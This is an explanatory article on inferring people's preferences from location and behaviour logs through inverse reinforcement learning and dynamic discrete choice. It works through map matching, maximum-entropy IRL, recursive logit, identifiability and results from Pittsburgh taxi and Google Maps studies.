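# Inferring people's preferences from logs of their everyday behaviour

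## What does it mean to infer preferences from logs?

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from what they do, instead of asking them. Economists, transport planners and machine-learning researchers all practise it, and much of their data now comes from logs. A log is a record of behaviour that a device or service makes as a by-product of ordinary use. For example, a phone stores its positions, a navigation app stores the roads its user took, and a website stores clicks. Logged behaviour is not meant to teach anyone, unlike a demonstration, which someone performs to show how a known task should be done, as a driving instructor does for a pupil.

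A phone's log might show a weekday morning car trip that starts at a house, pauses beside a school and reaches an office at 8:35, without using a toll road that would have saved nine minutes. The driver may have preferred losing nine minutes to paying the toll, or may never have heard of the toll road, and the logged positions and times would be the same in either case. A navigation app that assumed the first explanation would offer this driver toll-free routes from then on.

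### States, rewards and noisy choices

To compare such readings, researchers usually describe the trip as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, gives the standard definition. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For the car trip, the state could be the car's position, its destination and the time, and the actions would be the turns available at the next junction.

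The reward function is the part that stands for what the driver wants. It is a numerical score for situations and actions. A very simple one would subtract one point for each minute on the road and some further number of points for each euro of toll, and that further number is what the analyst would like to know. A policy, in this vocabulary, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. (Economists also use the word for taxes and regulations, which causes some confusion where the fields meet.)

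Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that maximises reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. Roughly, it searches for rewards that would have made the recorded actions likely.

That requires some account of how likely a person is to take an option that is not the best one. The usual account is the softmax choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality:

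P(a) ∝ exp(value(a) / noise)

Here value(a) is the reward of action *a* plus the rewards the person can expect afterwards, and the noise is a positive number. Suppose the toll road is worth −20 to the driver and the free road −25. With noise of 5, the odds in favour of the toll road are e¹, about 2.7 to 1, so the driver takes it on 73 per cent of mornings. With noise of 1, the odds are e⁵, about 148 to 1, so the driver almost never takes the free road. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the person becomes certain to pick the best option, and as it grows, the options become equally likely.

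The formula depends only on the ratio of value to noise. If both double, every probability stays the same, so no number of logged trips could determine the absolute size of the driver's rewards. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, so the scale of the reward function is not identifiable from these logs.

Researchers also interpret the noise differently. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always picks the best option but responds to things the analyst cannot see. Some IRL work treats the noise as mistakes. Both interpretations can use the same formula, but they have different implications for whether the driver was better off taking the occasional free road. It was the better choice on those mornings if the driver had unseen reasons for taking it, but if the driver took it by mistake, the toll road would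 have been better.

### From purchases to reward functions

In economics the idea goes back to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 proposed basing the theory of the consumer on purchases alone. Under the doctrine of revealed preference, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable has revealed a preference for the first. This assumes that the analyst knows what else the person could have chosen and that the person chooses consistently. Both assumptions come closer to holding in a shop than on a road network. In 1973 Daniel McFadden's random-utility models relaxed the consistency assumption by allowing for influences on choice that the analyst does not observe. But they dealt with single choices, and a car trip is a series of choices in which each turn changes what the driver can do next.

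*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) extended the approach to chains of choices by studying the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher had to weigh the money wasted by replacing an engine early against the risk of a breakdown with passengers on board. Rust used ten years of monthly odometer readings and workshop diary entries for 104 buses to estimate the costs that would make Zurcher's timing the best available. These included the customer goodwill that Zurcher thought a breakdown would lose, which no ledger recorded. Rust also lacked data on actual running costs and breakdowns, so he could not separate the components of the cost function. Economists call this family of methods dynamic discrete choice.

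Zurcher's diary was a log, since the company kept it to run a garage, but he was not a typical subject of one. Rust justified the assumption that Zurcher chose rationally partly by citing his more than 20 years' experience in bus maintenance and his need to keep his job. For phone and web records, a non-expert is someone with no special skill at the recorded task, whose goals may also differ from an expert's. Most drivers on a school run are non-experts at route planning, so Rust's justification does not apply to them.

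Ng and Russell (2000) introduced IRL to computer science in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defining the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". They wanted to use it to teach machines skilled behaviour and to find out what a natural system is optimising, so the original idea was wider than copying experts. They also recognised that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

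Research then focused mostly on experts. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* started from an expert demonstrating a task, such as driving. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defined the problem in terms of an expert's behaviour. Meanwhile, the mathematics became more like that used in economics. Rawat and Rust show that a leading form of IRL from 2010 is nearly the same as economists' dynamic discrete choice model under the usual assumptions about noise.

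### The appeal of logs and the case for curated data

Somebody has to take the time to give a demonstration. But for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), Steinhardt and Evans write in the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, "any record of human behavior is a potential data source". They note that Facebook's logs alone supply trillions of data points. Their interest in IRL comes from AI safety, where Stuart Russell and others have proposed it as a way for machines to learn human values.

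Steinhardt and Evans conclude that inverse reinforcement learning needs curated data. A video of two pilots in a cockpit shows neither the full state of the aircraft nor a list of actions, and someone has to decide what counts as an action. If an attacker hits one pilot and he strikes back by reflex, a standard action classifier will determine whether the blow counts as an expression of his values, without anyone having considered the question. Computer logs are much cleaner, since a service can store what was on the screen and what the user clicked, but the three kinds of error that Steinhardt and Evans identify can still occur.

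If an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) system wrongly assumes that a person could have done something, it will infer that the person strongly wished not to do it. The system needs the choice set, meaning the options the person could take and was aware of when choosing, but logs rarely contain it.

A system can make a similar error if it misjudges what a person knew. Suppose someone travels to a café that has already closed. If the system assumes the person knew the opening hours, it has to find another motive for the trip, such as a fondness for walking, and will miss that the person wanted a drink.

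Long-term plans are even harder to infer. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal can predict all of them, but it may score lower than the wrong model if it gets small details of the plan wrong. To see a plan unfold, an analyst would want panel data, which follow the same people over time, but services more often hold short snapshots of many different people. Rohin Shah, who edited the sequence, notes above the post that this is a practical problem that would disappear if one had a person's entire policy.

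All of these are cases of misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of the person and how the person actually chooses. Misspecification is easy to overlook because the usual training procedure rewards a model only for predicting the recorded actions, and a false account of someone's wishes can do that very well. A model with a truer structure does not always predict better. Steinhardt and Evans give an example from language modelling, where models built on the tree structure of grammar did worse at predicting the next word than models that ignored it. They grant that it is reasonable to expect a correct account of someone's goals to predict best in the end, since a student working towards an exam studies differently from one who reads for pleasure, and a detailed enough log would show the difference. The language example does not show how often the problem arises with people's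 goals, and neither do the café and the boring task, which are invented cases.

### Four layers and one avoided road

For travel, a more systematic way to keep these errors apart comes from Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how researchers model routes and daily schedules. It splits any travel record into four layers. The environment is what can physically and legally happen: the road network, timetables, available vehicles, traffic. The objective is what the traveller is after, and it ranks the feasible trips by time, money, comfort and so on. The choice mechanism turns that ranking into probabilities, and takes in what the traveller knows and expects. The observation layer covers how the trip became data, with its GPS errors and missing stretches. In simplified notation, the probability of a trip and its record together is:

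P(trip, record) = P(start) × ∏ₜ [ P(actionₜ | stateₜ) × P(stateₜ₊₁ | stateₜ, actionₜ) ] × P(record | trip)

The first factor inside the brackets is the policy, the second describes the environment, and the last factor in the whole expression is the observation layer. The reward function has no factor of its own. It enters only through the policy, which combines the objective with the choice mechanism, and an analyst who gets another layer wrong will tend to compensate by adjusting the reward. On this point, Tran and colleagues warn that a legal prohibition is not necessarily a strong dislike, and that GPS error is not randomness in the driver.

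Their running example resembles the trip described earlier. A traveller must drop a child at school by a fixed time, get to work and perhaps buy groceries on the way home, and the city introduces a toll. They list six possible explanations for why the traveller might then avoid the tolled road. These explanations can be sorted by layer, and they lead to very different predictions about what the traveller would do if the city removed the toll.

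| Why the log shows a detour | Layer | If the toll fell to zero |
|---|---|---|
| The driver is sensitive to the price | Objective | The driver takes the toll road |
| The school deadline rules the toll road out | Environment | No change while the school run lasts |
| The driver lacks access to a suitable vehicle | Environment | No change |
| The driver has incomplete information | Choice mechanism | No change until the driver learns more |
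| The GPS record has a gap | Observation | Perhaps no change, since the driver may already use the toll road |
| Other drivers have congested the road | Environment | Possibly more congestion, and a stronger reason to stay away |

An unrestricted reward model can fit the log equally well in all six cases by giving the toll road a low score. But a city that used the model to forecast the effect of scrapping the toll would be right in one case and probably wrong in the others. More trips of the same kind are of limited help, because a school deadline recurs every weekday. Other sources help more. A household survey can record the school run and the vehicles available, though it may cover only a day or two. GPS covers many days but records little about why people made their trips.

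### Prediction, imitation and what is good for the person

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the inference is for. A traffic planner who wants to know how many cars will use the free road next Tuesday needs only a prediction. Any of the six explanations is good enough for that, provided next Tuesday resembles the days in the log.

The goal of imitation is a policy that a machine can follow in the person's place. Rawat and Rust note that a system can learn such a policy from pairs of states and actions without assuming that the actions were optimal. However, the system also copies a non-expert's mistakes. Tran and colleagues explain that a single error can also carry the system into a situation absent from the data, after which its choices get worse. Estimating a reward function first may help, but successful imitation is weak evidence that the estimate is correct. Abbeel and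 Ng proved that their method performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

The most demanding aim is to learn what would be good for the person. Economists routinely draw such conclusions. Rawat and Rust cite a study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The study then calculated that lowering this tax and raising the fuel tax would leave most citizens better off. This calculation treats the preferences that explain people's choices as the measure of their welfare.

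Steinhardt and Evans reject that as a general rule, using the example of a long-term smoker named Bob. Bob would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the health effects or expects to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, and an assistant that accepted it would offer him cigarettes. His behaviour may never contradict the theory, so Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL would fail to find his true values even with unlimited data from randomly varied situations. People who doubt that Bob values smoking rely on knowledge about addiction that is not in the log.

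Someone could reject the example by holding that Bob's choices are the only standard for what is good for him. That position is coherent, but it gives up any distinction between what a person does and what serves them, and few people hold it about addiction. On a milder view, which Steinhardt and Evans attribute to various writers, choices are better evidence of a person's values when they follow long thought, expert advice or a trial period. Predicting those choices would then be enough to learn someone's values, but a location log contains very few of them, since a driver settles most turns in a second or two.

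## How is a preference calculated from a record of movements?

A location log is a list of coordinates and times. To calculate preferences from it, an analyst has to match the points to roads, divide the record into trips, describe the roads, and fit a handful of weights, such as how strongly the driver avoids an extra minute or an extra left turn. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied all of these steps to the GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Several of the steps rest on assumptions about how people drive, and the analyst makes some of those assumptions before estimating any preference.

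### From coordinates to roads

*Hidden Markov Map Matching Through Noise and Sparseness* (Newson and Krumm, 2009) explains why matching each GPS point separately to the nearest road fails. An error of a few metres can put a car on a parallel street, and the resulting routes are full of strange U-turns and loops. Tall buildings and tunnels can displace many points in a row.

Their method considers all the points of a trip together. It is a hidden Markov model, which means that it treats the GPS points as noisy measurements of something unseen, in this case the sequence of road segments the car was on. It scores each candidate sequence by multiplying two kinds of probability:

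P(point | road) ∝ exp(−½ × (distance from point to road / σ)²)

P(next road | road) ∝ exp(−|driving distance − straight-line distance| / β)

Here σ is the typical GPS error, which Newson and Krumm estimated at 4.07 metres for their receiver, and β sets the tolerance for indirect routes. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the sequence with the highest product without trying every combination.

Suppose a point lies 4 metres from a service road and 8 metres from the main road beside it. Based on that point alone, the service road is about 4 times as likely as the main road. But if getting onto the service road would add 100 metres to the drive, and β is 10 metres, the second formula makes that move about 22,000 times less likely than staying on the main road, so the main road is much more likely overall.

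Newson and Krumm tried the method on an 80-kilometre drive around Seattle. With one point per second, it recovered the route exactly. With one point every 30 seconds, it wrongly added or left out road totalling 0.11 per cent of the route's length. The test was favourable because it used a single planned drive, the researchers estimated σ and β from that same drive, and they prepared the reference route by correcting the method's own output by hand.

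The second formula already assumes that people drive fairly directly from one point to the next. This hardly matters when the points are seconds apart. When they are several minutes apart, a route planner has to fill each gap, and Newson and Krumm set theirs to find the shortest route. If the driver took a longer and quieter road, the matched record may show the shorter one, and a reward function fitted to that record will overstate how much the driver cares about distance. Tran and colleagues recommend keeping every route that is consistent with the points and weighting each by its probability, instead of choosing one match before estimation starts.

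### From roads to a decision problem

Ziebart and colleagues matched their points with a related technique, a particle filter, which tracks many guesses about the car's position at once. They then treated any long enough stop as the end of a trip, which gave about 13,000 trips, and discarded roughly 30 per cent of these as too short, too noisy or too full of loops.

The minimum length for a stop to count as the end of a trip can change what the driver appears to want. If a parent stops outside a school for one minute and the minimum is longer, the record will contain a single trip from home to the office with an unexplained detour past the school. The detour will then look like a preference for the kinds of road along it. If the stop is long enough to count, the record will contain two fairly direct trips.

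The road network then becomes a Markov decision process (MDP). For the area around Pittsburgh, Ziebart and colleagues used more than 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each permitted move from a segment to the next. Each action leads to a known next state. The destination is an absorbing state, meaning that the trip ends there and no further penalties are added. Trips to the airport and the station are therefore slightly different MDPs on the same map. To learn from both together, the researchers assumed that a driver's weights are the same for every destination, which might not hold for a driver hurrying to catch a plane.

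The choice of states depends on the log. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues, 2021) uses records from roadside sensors rather than GPS points. The 272 sensors, in Fortaleza, Brazil, identify vehicles by their number plates. A state in the model is a sensor's location, and an action is the choice of which sensor to pass next. Successive sensors can be kilometres apart, so a model of this kind cannot estimate how much drivers want to avoid the turns between them.

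The next decision is which features of a route may matter. Ziebart and colleagues described each route by 22 counts, including the miles driven on each type of road, at each level of speed and on each number of lanes, and the number of left, right, hard left and hard right turns. The reward of a route is a weighted sum of these counts:

reward(route) = θ · f(route)

Here f(route) is the list of counts and θ is the list of weights to estimate. Tolls are not among the 22 features, so if a driver avoided a toll road because of its price, the estimated weights of that road's features, such as high speed or several lanes, would fall.

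### Maximum entropy

Abbeel and Ng proposed choosing weights so that the resulting behaviour has the same average feature counts as the recorded behaviour. If the logged trips contain two left turns on average, the model's trips should too. Ziebart and colleagues point out that many probability distributions over the routes give the same averages, so matching the averages does not determine which distribution to use.

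They choose the spread with the greatest entropy, −Σ P log P, which is a measure of how even the probabilities are. Any other choice would favour some routes over others for reasons that the features do not contain. To find it, one attaches a multiplier to each requirement (θ for the feature averages and λ for the probabilities summing to one) and sets the derivative with respect to each route's probability to zero:

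−log P(route) − 1 + θ · f(route) + λ = 0

Solving for P gives

P(route) = exp(θ · f(route)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible routes. The multipliers have become the reward weights, and the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This is the softmax choice rule applied to whole routes, with the noise set to 1.

It remains to find the weights under which the logged trips are most probable. For trips between the same two places, the average log-probability is

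L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ)

where f̃ is the average of the feature counts in the log. The derivative of log Z is the average feature count that the model predicts, so

gradient of L = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

If the model predicts an average of three left turns per trip and the log averages two, the gradient for left turns is negative, and the next step increases the penalty for left turns. Fitting stops when the predicted and logged averages match for every feature. On a road network, L has no local peaks below its maximum, so small steps uphill lead to the best fit from any starting point.

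### A toll road in numbers

A case with two routes and one feature can be worked by hand. Suppose that drivers can choose between two free roads, one taking 20 minutes and the other 25, and that 73 of 100 logged trips use the faster one. The average trip in the log takes 0.73 × 20 + 0.27 × 25 = 21.35 minutes. The analyst tries several weights for a minute of driving:

| Weight per minute | Predicted share on the faster road | Expected minutes | Observed minus expected |
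|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 22.50 | −1.15 |
| −0.1 | 62% | 21.89 | −0.54 |
| −0.2 | 73% | 21.34 | about 0 |
| −0.3 | 82% | 20.91 | +0.44 |

The best-fitting weight is −0.2, which means each extra minute lowers a route's reward by 0.2 units. With only two routes, the log of the odds gives the same figure directly, because it equals the difference in reward. The natural log of 73/27 is about 1, and dividing that by the five-minute difference between the routes gives 0.2. A hundred trips is a small sample, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.11 to 0.29 units per minute.

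These trips contain no information about money. Suppose the same drivers also face a choice between a 20-minute road with a $2 toll and a 30-minute free road, and split evenly. An even split means equal rewards. If a dollar costs c units, then

−0.2 × 20 − 2c = −0.2 × 30

which gives c = 1. A minute costs 0.2 units and a dollar costs 1 unit, so the drivers would pay 20 cents to save a minute, or $12 an hour. Transport economists call this the value of time and use it to judge whether a new road is worth its price.

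The $12 figure depends on both sets of trips. Paying $2 to save ten minutes comes to $12 an hour, so the even split fits that rate, but drivers who cared about neither time nor money would also split evenly. The first set of trips rules this out by showing that drivers do care about time. It also makes forecasts possible. If the toll fell to $1, the toll road would be worth −5 and the free road −6, and about 73 per cent of drivers would pay the toll.

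The $12 figure depends on the evidence for the even split. If that also came from 100 trips, sampling error alone could put the value of time between about $10 and $15 an hour, even with the weight of a minute held at 0.2. Tran and colleagues add the condition that nothing unrecorded may vary along with the toll or the travel time, which a larger sample would not ensure. Suppose the toll road is also smoother, and drivers value this at half a unit. The even split then implies that a dollar counts for 1.25 units, and the value of time is $9.60 an hour rather than $12. The calculation also assumes that the drivers knew about the toll road.

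### Too many routes to list

To compute Z in a real city, an analyst would have to add up every possible route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid the list by working backwards from the destination. In the notation that economists and computer scientists now share, with the noise still set to 1, their method is a soft Bellman recursion:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(r(s, a) + V(s′)), with V(destination) = 0

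P(a | s) = exp(r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s))

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and s′ is the state the action leads to. V(s) is the value of being at *s* with the rest of the trip still to drive. The ordinary Bellman equation of dynamic programming takes the maximum over the actions. The soft version takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is always a little higher than the value of the best action and rises further when there are several good ones.

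These turn-by-turn probabilities reproduce the formula for whole routes. When one multiplies them along a route, each V(s′) cancels against the −V(s) of the next step. Only the first value and the last remain, and the last is zero:

P(route) = exp(total reward − V(start))

So exp(V(start)) is the Z of the earlier formula, and the recursion has computed it with one equation for each state.

Ziebart and colleagues use a small example to show why the soft maximum matters. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. Some earlier IRL methods applied the softmax rule at each junction but valued each turn by the best route beyond it. The two options at the first junction then look equally good, so the separate route gets 50 per cent and the two that share a start get 25 per cent each. On the way back from B to A, the percentages are different. The soft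 recursion gives the shared stretch a higher value because two good routes lie beyond it. Two thirds of the drivers therefore take that stretch, and each route gets one third in both directions.

Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues show that the recursion becomes a set of linear equations if one solves for exp(V) instead of V. A computer can therefore find Z exactly, even though a driver could in principle circle a block any number of times and the number of routes is infinite. The method does fail if circling is too cheap. Suppose that a driver at a junction can go straight to the destination at a cost of 1, or drive round either of two blocks at a cost of 0.5 and return to the same junction. Then

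exp(V) = e⁻¹ + 2e⁻⁰·⁵ × exp(V)

Since 2e⁻⁰·⁵ is about 1.21, each further circuit adds more to the sum than the one before, and the sum grows without limit. Solving the equation anyway gives a negative number for exp(V), which is impossible. Ziebart and colleagues note that the sum can diverge even if every road has a negative reward. For their taxi data they considered only a fixed class of reasonably good routes, which was faster and limited the loops.

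After the backward pass, the program runs a forward pass. It starts the driver at the origin, applies the probabilities at each junction and adds up the expected number of visits to each road segment. It multiplies these numbers by the features of each segment to get the expected feature counts, then subtracts those from the observed counts to get the gradient. The program then adjusts the weights and repeats both passes until the expected and observed counts agree.

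### The same model in transport economics

Transport economists derived the same equations from a different starting point. Their older models treated a trip as one choice from a list of candidate routes. Analysts had to generate this list without knowing which routes the driver had considered, and Tran and colleagues warn that a badly generated list can bias the estimates. In *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013) removed the need for a list by modelling the choice of each successive road. They proved that this model, now known as recursive logit, is equivalent to a single softmax choice among infinitely many routes.

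In the economists' derivation, a driver at a junction takes the turn with the highest reward, r(s, a) + V(s′) + ε. The term ε is the part the driver sees but the analyst doesn't, such as a delivery van blocking a lane. If each ε is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the softmax formula gives the chance that a given turn is the best. The average value of the best turn is then the logarithm of the sum of exponentials. This average is the V of the recursion, which *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis* (Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger, 2015) describes as the expected maximum utility from a position in the network to the destination.

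Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy IRL is the special case of this random-utility model with Gumbel errors and a discount factor of 1, so that a later minute counts as much as an earlier one. Recursive logit and maximum-entropy IRL coincide only if, in addition, each action always has the same outcome, the rewards add up along the route, the trip ends at the destination, and the noise is the same size at every junction. Tran and colleagues stress that if one of these conditions fails, the simple formula for whole routes no longer applies unchanged. Ziebart and colleagues' version for uncertain outcomes is an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on how people behave.

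The model assumes that the ε terms are independent, which is hard to believe for ordinary drivers. Someone who hates a junction because of an old accident hates it every morning, but the model draws a new ε for each visit. The model also ignores how much routes overlap. Suppose that a toll road and a free road are equally attractive, and that the toll road has two exits that lead to the destination equally fast. The model treats these as three routes and assigns a third of the trips to each, so it predicts that two thirds of drivers will take the toll road, although most people would say they had two options.

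Economists have proposed several corrections. The 2013 model adds a feature, called link size, that adjusts the reward of overlapping routes. Mai and colleagues let the size of the noise vary between roads. Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen (2021), in *A perturbed utility route choice model*, start from the flow of traffic over the whole network instead of from single routes, so drivers in their model substitute more readily between routes that share roads. The model can be estimated with linear regression alone, and they did this using 1,337,096 GPS traces. Tran and colleagues point out that different combinations of routes can produce the same flows, so the model may not reveal how one traveller's tastes differ from another's.

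### What the data fix and what they leave open

Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues prove that the scale of the rewards can't be identified from whole routes, just as it can't from single choices. The 0.2 units a minute in the toll example therefore depends on having set the noise to 1, but the $12 an hour does not, because it is a ratio of two weights. The unknown scale also makes it risky to compare different people's weights. Suppose a second driver's log yields 0.4 units a minute and 2 units a dollar, double the weights found above. Both drivers value time at $12 an hour, but the second may care twice as much about time and money, or may choose with half as much noise.

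Adding the same amount to every road segment, however, changes how routes with many segments compare with routes with few, so logs contain information about that amount. Ziebart and colleagues estimated it for their taxi drivers as equal to 1.4 seconds of driving per segment.

A more troublesome ambiguity is reward shaping. Rawat and Rust describe the whole family of rewards that produce the same behaviour as a given reward *r*. With a discount factor of 1 and certain outcomes, its members are

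r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + h(s′) − h(s)

where h assigns any number at all to each place on the map. Along a route these additions cancel, except for h at the destination minus h at the origin. Every route between those two points gains or loses the same amount, so every choice stays the same. It does not help to log trips to many destinations, since the additions cancel in the same way for each of them.

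Suppose that the 20-minute toll road has two ten-minute halves, and that drivers pay the $2 in the first half. With the weights found above, the first half is worth −4 and the second −2. If h is 4 at the midpoint and zero at both ends, the first half becomes worth 0 and the second −6. Someone who looked at the new scores would conclude that drivers do not mind the toll but strongly dislike the second half of the road. The total is −6 with both sets of scores, so no log of trips along the whole road could show which set is right.

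The two sets of scores give different predictions once the network changes. Suppose the city opens a free road from the origin to the midpoint that takes 12 minutes. Nobody has driven it, so the analyst scores it by its travel time, at −2.4. With the first set of scores, the route that takes the new road and then the second half of the toll road scores −4.4, and drivers would choose it over the 30-minute free road by about 5 to 1. With the second set, the same route scores −8.4, and drivers would choose the 30-minute road by about 11 to 1.

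A short list of features removes much of this freedom. If only minutes and dollars count, the scores 0 and −6 would require a penalty of 0.6 units a minute, and the 30-minute free road would then be worth −18 instead of −6, which contradicts the even split. The problem grows as the reward function becomes more flexible. A model that gives each of Pittsburgh's 900,000 moves its own reward has about 900,000 unknowns. The probabilities at each of the 300,000 segments must sum to one, so even perfect knowledge of the drivers' behaviour gives only about 600,000 independent numbers. Rawat and Rust describe an extreme case in which the analyst sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often people take it, which fits the log perfectly but adds no information to it.

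One remedy is to assume that the analyst knows the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", since a model with the wrong values would still fit the recorded behaviour perfectly. A better remedy is to observe the same people in two different environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that this determines the rewards up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. For drivers, a closed bridge or a new ramp might provide the second environment, if the log covers the same people before and after the change.

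Some forecasts need no remedy because both sets of scores give the same result. If the city raises the existing toll by $1, the toll road's total score falls by one unit to −7 in both sets, and both imply that about 27 per cent of drivers will still pay.

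## What have large location logs revealed, and how well has it been checked?

Maximum-entropy fitting produces a set of weights for any log, even if the people in it were lost. To check whether the weights are meaningful, researchers usually fit them to some of the trips and test how well they predict the rest. Most findings about travellers from large location logs depend on this test.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers

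Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, applied the test to the Pittsburgh taxi records. Twenty-five Yellow Cab drivers used GPS recorders for three months and covered more than 100,000 miles. They had between one month and 40 years of experience, with a median of nine years, and the researchers regarded them as experts who knew the alternative roads. The researchers pooled all the drivers' data, fitted a single set of weights to 80 per cent of the trips, and tested it on the other 20 per cent.

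| Prediction | Best rival method | Rival's result | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn, with the destination known | The usual turn after the same few roads | 86.2% correct | 93.2% correct |
| Whole route, matching at least 90% of the distance | The fastest route | 44.0% matched | 61.0% matched |
| Destination, after 10% of the trip | Assume the driver is heading there efficiently | 7.7 km off | 6.7 km off |
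| Destination, after 90% of the trip | The same | 3.7 km off | 3.3 km off |

The turn figures come from 55,725 decisions at junctions with more than one way out, where random guessing would be right 46.4 per cent of the time. The rival method counts what drivers did earlier at the same junction, so it has little data for junctions that few training trips passed. Weights on features such as speed and turns also apply to roads that no training trip used. Adding the time of day, the day of the week and traffic reports raised accuracy by about two percentage points, to 93.2 per cent.

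The method predicts a destination by scoring how well the stretch driven so far fits a sensible route to each possible place, then multiplying that score by how often trips from that origin end there. It did not lead throughout the trip. When drivers had completed 60 per cent of it, the method's predictions were off by 4.7 km, compared with 4.5 km for the rival method.

The route figures suggest that these drivers were not simply minimising travel time, at least as the researchers estimated it from each road's length and speed category. Ziebart and colleagues cite an earlier study of 102 drivers, in which only 35 per cent of 2,517 trips followed the fastest route according to a commercial planner. They also showed 21 students maps of familiar trips and asked which route they would take in different circumstances, such as rush hour or snow. For one pair of places with seven routes, no route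 ever got more than eight votes. Fifteen of the students switched routes depending on the circumstances.

A model with a single set of weights for everybody treats such differences between people as noise. Ziebart and colleagues expected ordinary drivers' routes to be somewhat harder to predict than taxi drivers' routes, because ordinary drivers choose less efficient routes. They expected ordinary drivers' destinations to be much easier to predict, because ordinary drivers visit fewer places. They could not test either expectation with the taxi data.

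### Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, extended the approach to ordinary drivers and to most of the world's roads. Their Markov decision process (MDP) had 200 million states, compared with 300,000 for Pittsburgh. The log contained de-identified trips that people made over two weeks while using the app's navigation. The researchers removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS or were unusually long. They trained on 110 million routes and tested on 10 million from other dates.

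They compared the learned rewards with two methods that don't learn from trips. One picks the fastest route. The other, which Google Maps already had, adds hand-tuned penalties for things drivers tend to dislike, such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The main measure was the share of recorded car trips that exactly matched each method's top-ranked route. Worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9 per cent of trips, the hand-tuned method 42.8 per cent and the learned rewards 49.6 per cent.

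Barnes and colleagues report the last step as a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. Their headline claim is a gain of 16 to 24 per cent "at a global scale", but the 24 per cent is for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers and comes from nine test areas, including Cairo, Kolkata, Manila and Nottingham. They had no global data for these vehicles. The gains for cars varied widely between cities, from 3 per cent in Sydney to 43 per cent in Kyoto.

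A match rate of one half is better than it sounds, because the average car trip in the data crossed about 100 road segments and a trip with one wrong segment counts as a miss. If errors were independent, a model that got 99.3 per cent of segments right would still miss about half of the trips. On a looser measure, the overlap between the predicted and actual routes, the learned rewards scored 72 per cent and the hand-tuned method 69 per cent.

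Nobody has measured the largest share of trips that an app could match if it ranks one route first for everybody. Such an app cannot match everyone when people disagree about the best route. For the trip the Pittsburgh students disagreed about most, even the best single choice would have matched only 38 per cent of them. The 50 per cent of trips that Google's model misses therefore include some that no such model could match, along with some missed because of wrong turns or errors in the model.

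Some of the apparent preferences may be reactions to traffic. For engineering reasons, the model used travel times predicted from past traffic, not live travel times. If a jam made drivers leave their usual road one morning, those trips would count as evidence that they disliked the road. Because everyone in the log was using navigation, some matches may also have occurred because drivers followed the app's advice.

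### A planning horizon of ten steps

The full maximum-entropy calculation covers every possible route to the destination, which is slow on a large network. Barnes and colleagues' algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), applies this calculation only to the next few road segments and assumes that the driver takes the best route after that. The number of segments is the planning horizon, H.

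RHIP starts with a standard shortest-path method, Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the best route from every point to the destination. It then applies the soft recursion from the taxi study a fixed number of times:

V₀(s) = total reward of the best route from s

Vₕ(s) = log Σₐ exp(r(s, a) + Vₕ₋₁(s′)), for h = 1, 2, …, H

P(a | s) ∝ exp(r(s, a) + V_{H−1}(s′))

Each round adds one segment to the stretch over which all the alternatives count. To adjust the rewards, the program goes through a logged trip point by point and compares two imaginary drivers. The first takes the turn the real driver took, and the second picks a turn using the probabilities above. Both then make random choices up to the horizon and follow the best route from there. The program raises the reward of roads the first driver uses more and lowers the reward of roads the second uses more.

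Several older methods are special cases of RHIP. With an unlimited horizon, RHIP is maximum-entropy IRL. With a horizon of one, it is a version of Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, which valued each turn by the best route beyond it. With a horizon of zero, it assumes the driver always takes the best route. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch, RHIP predicts that half of the drivers will take the shared stretch if the horizon is one, and two thirds if the horizon reaches the second junction.

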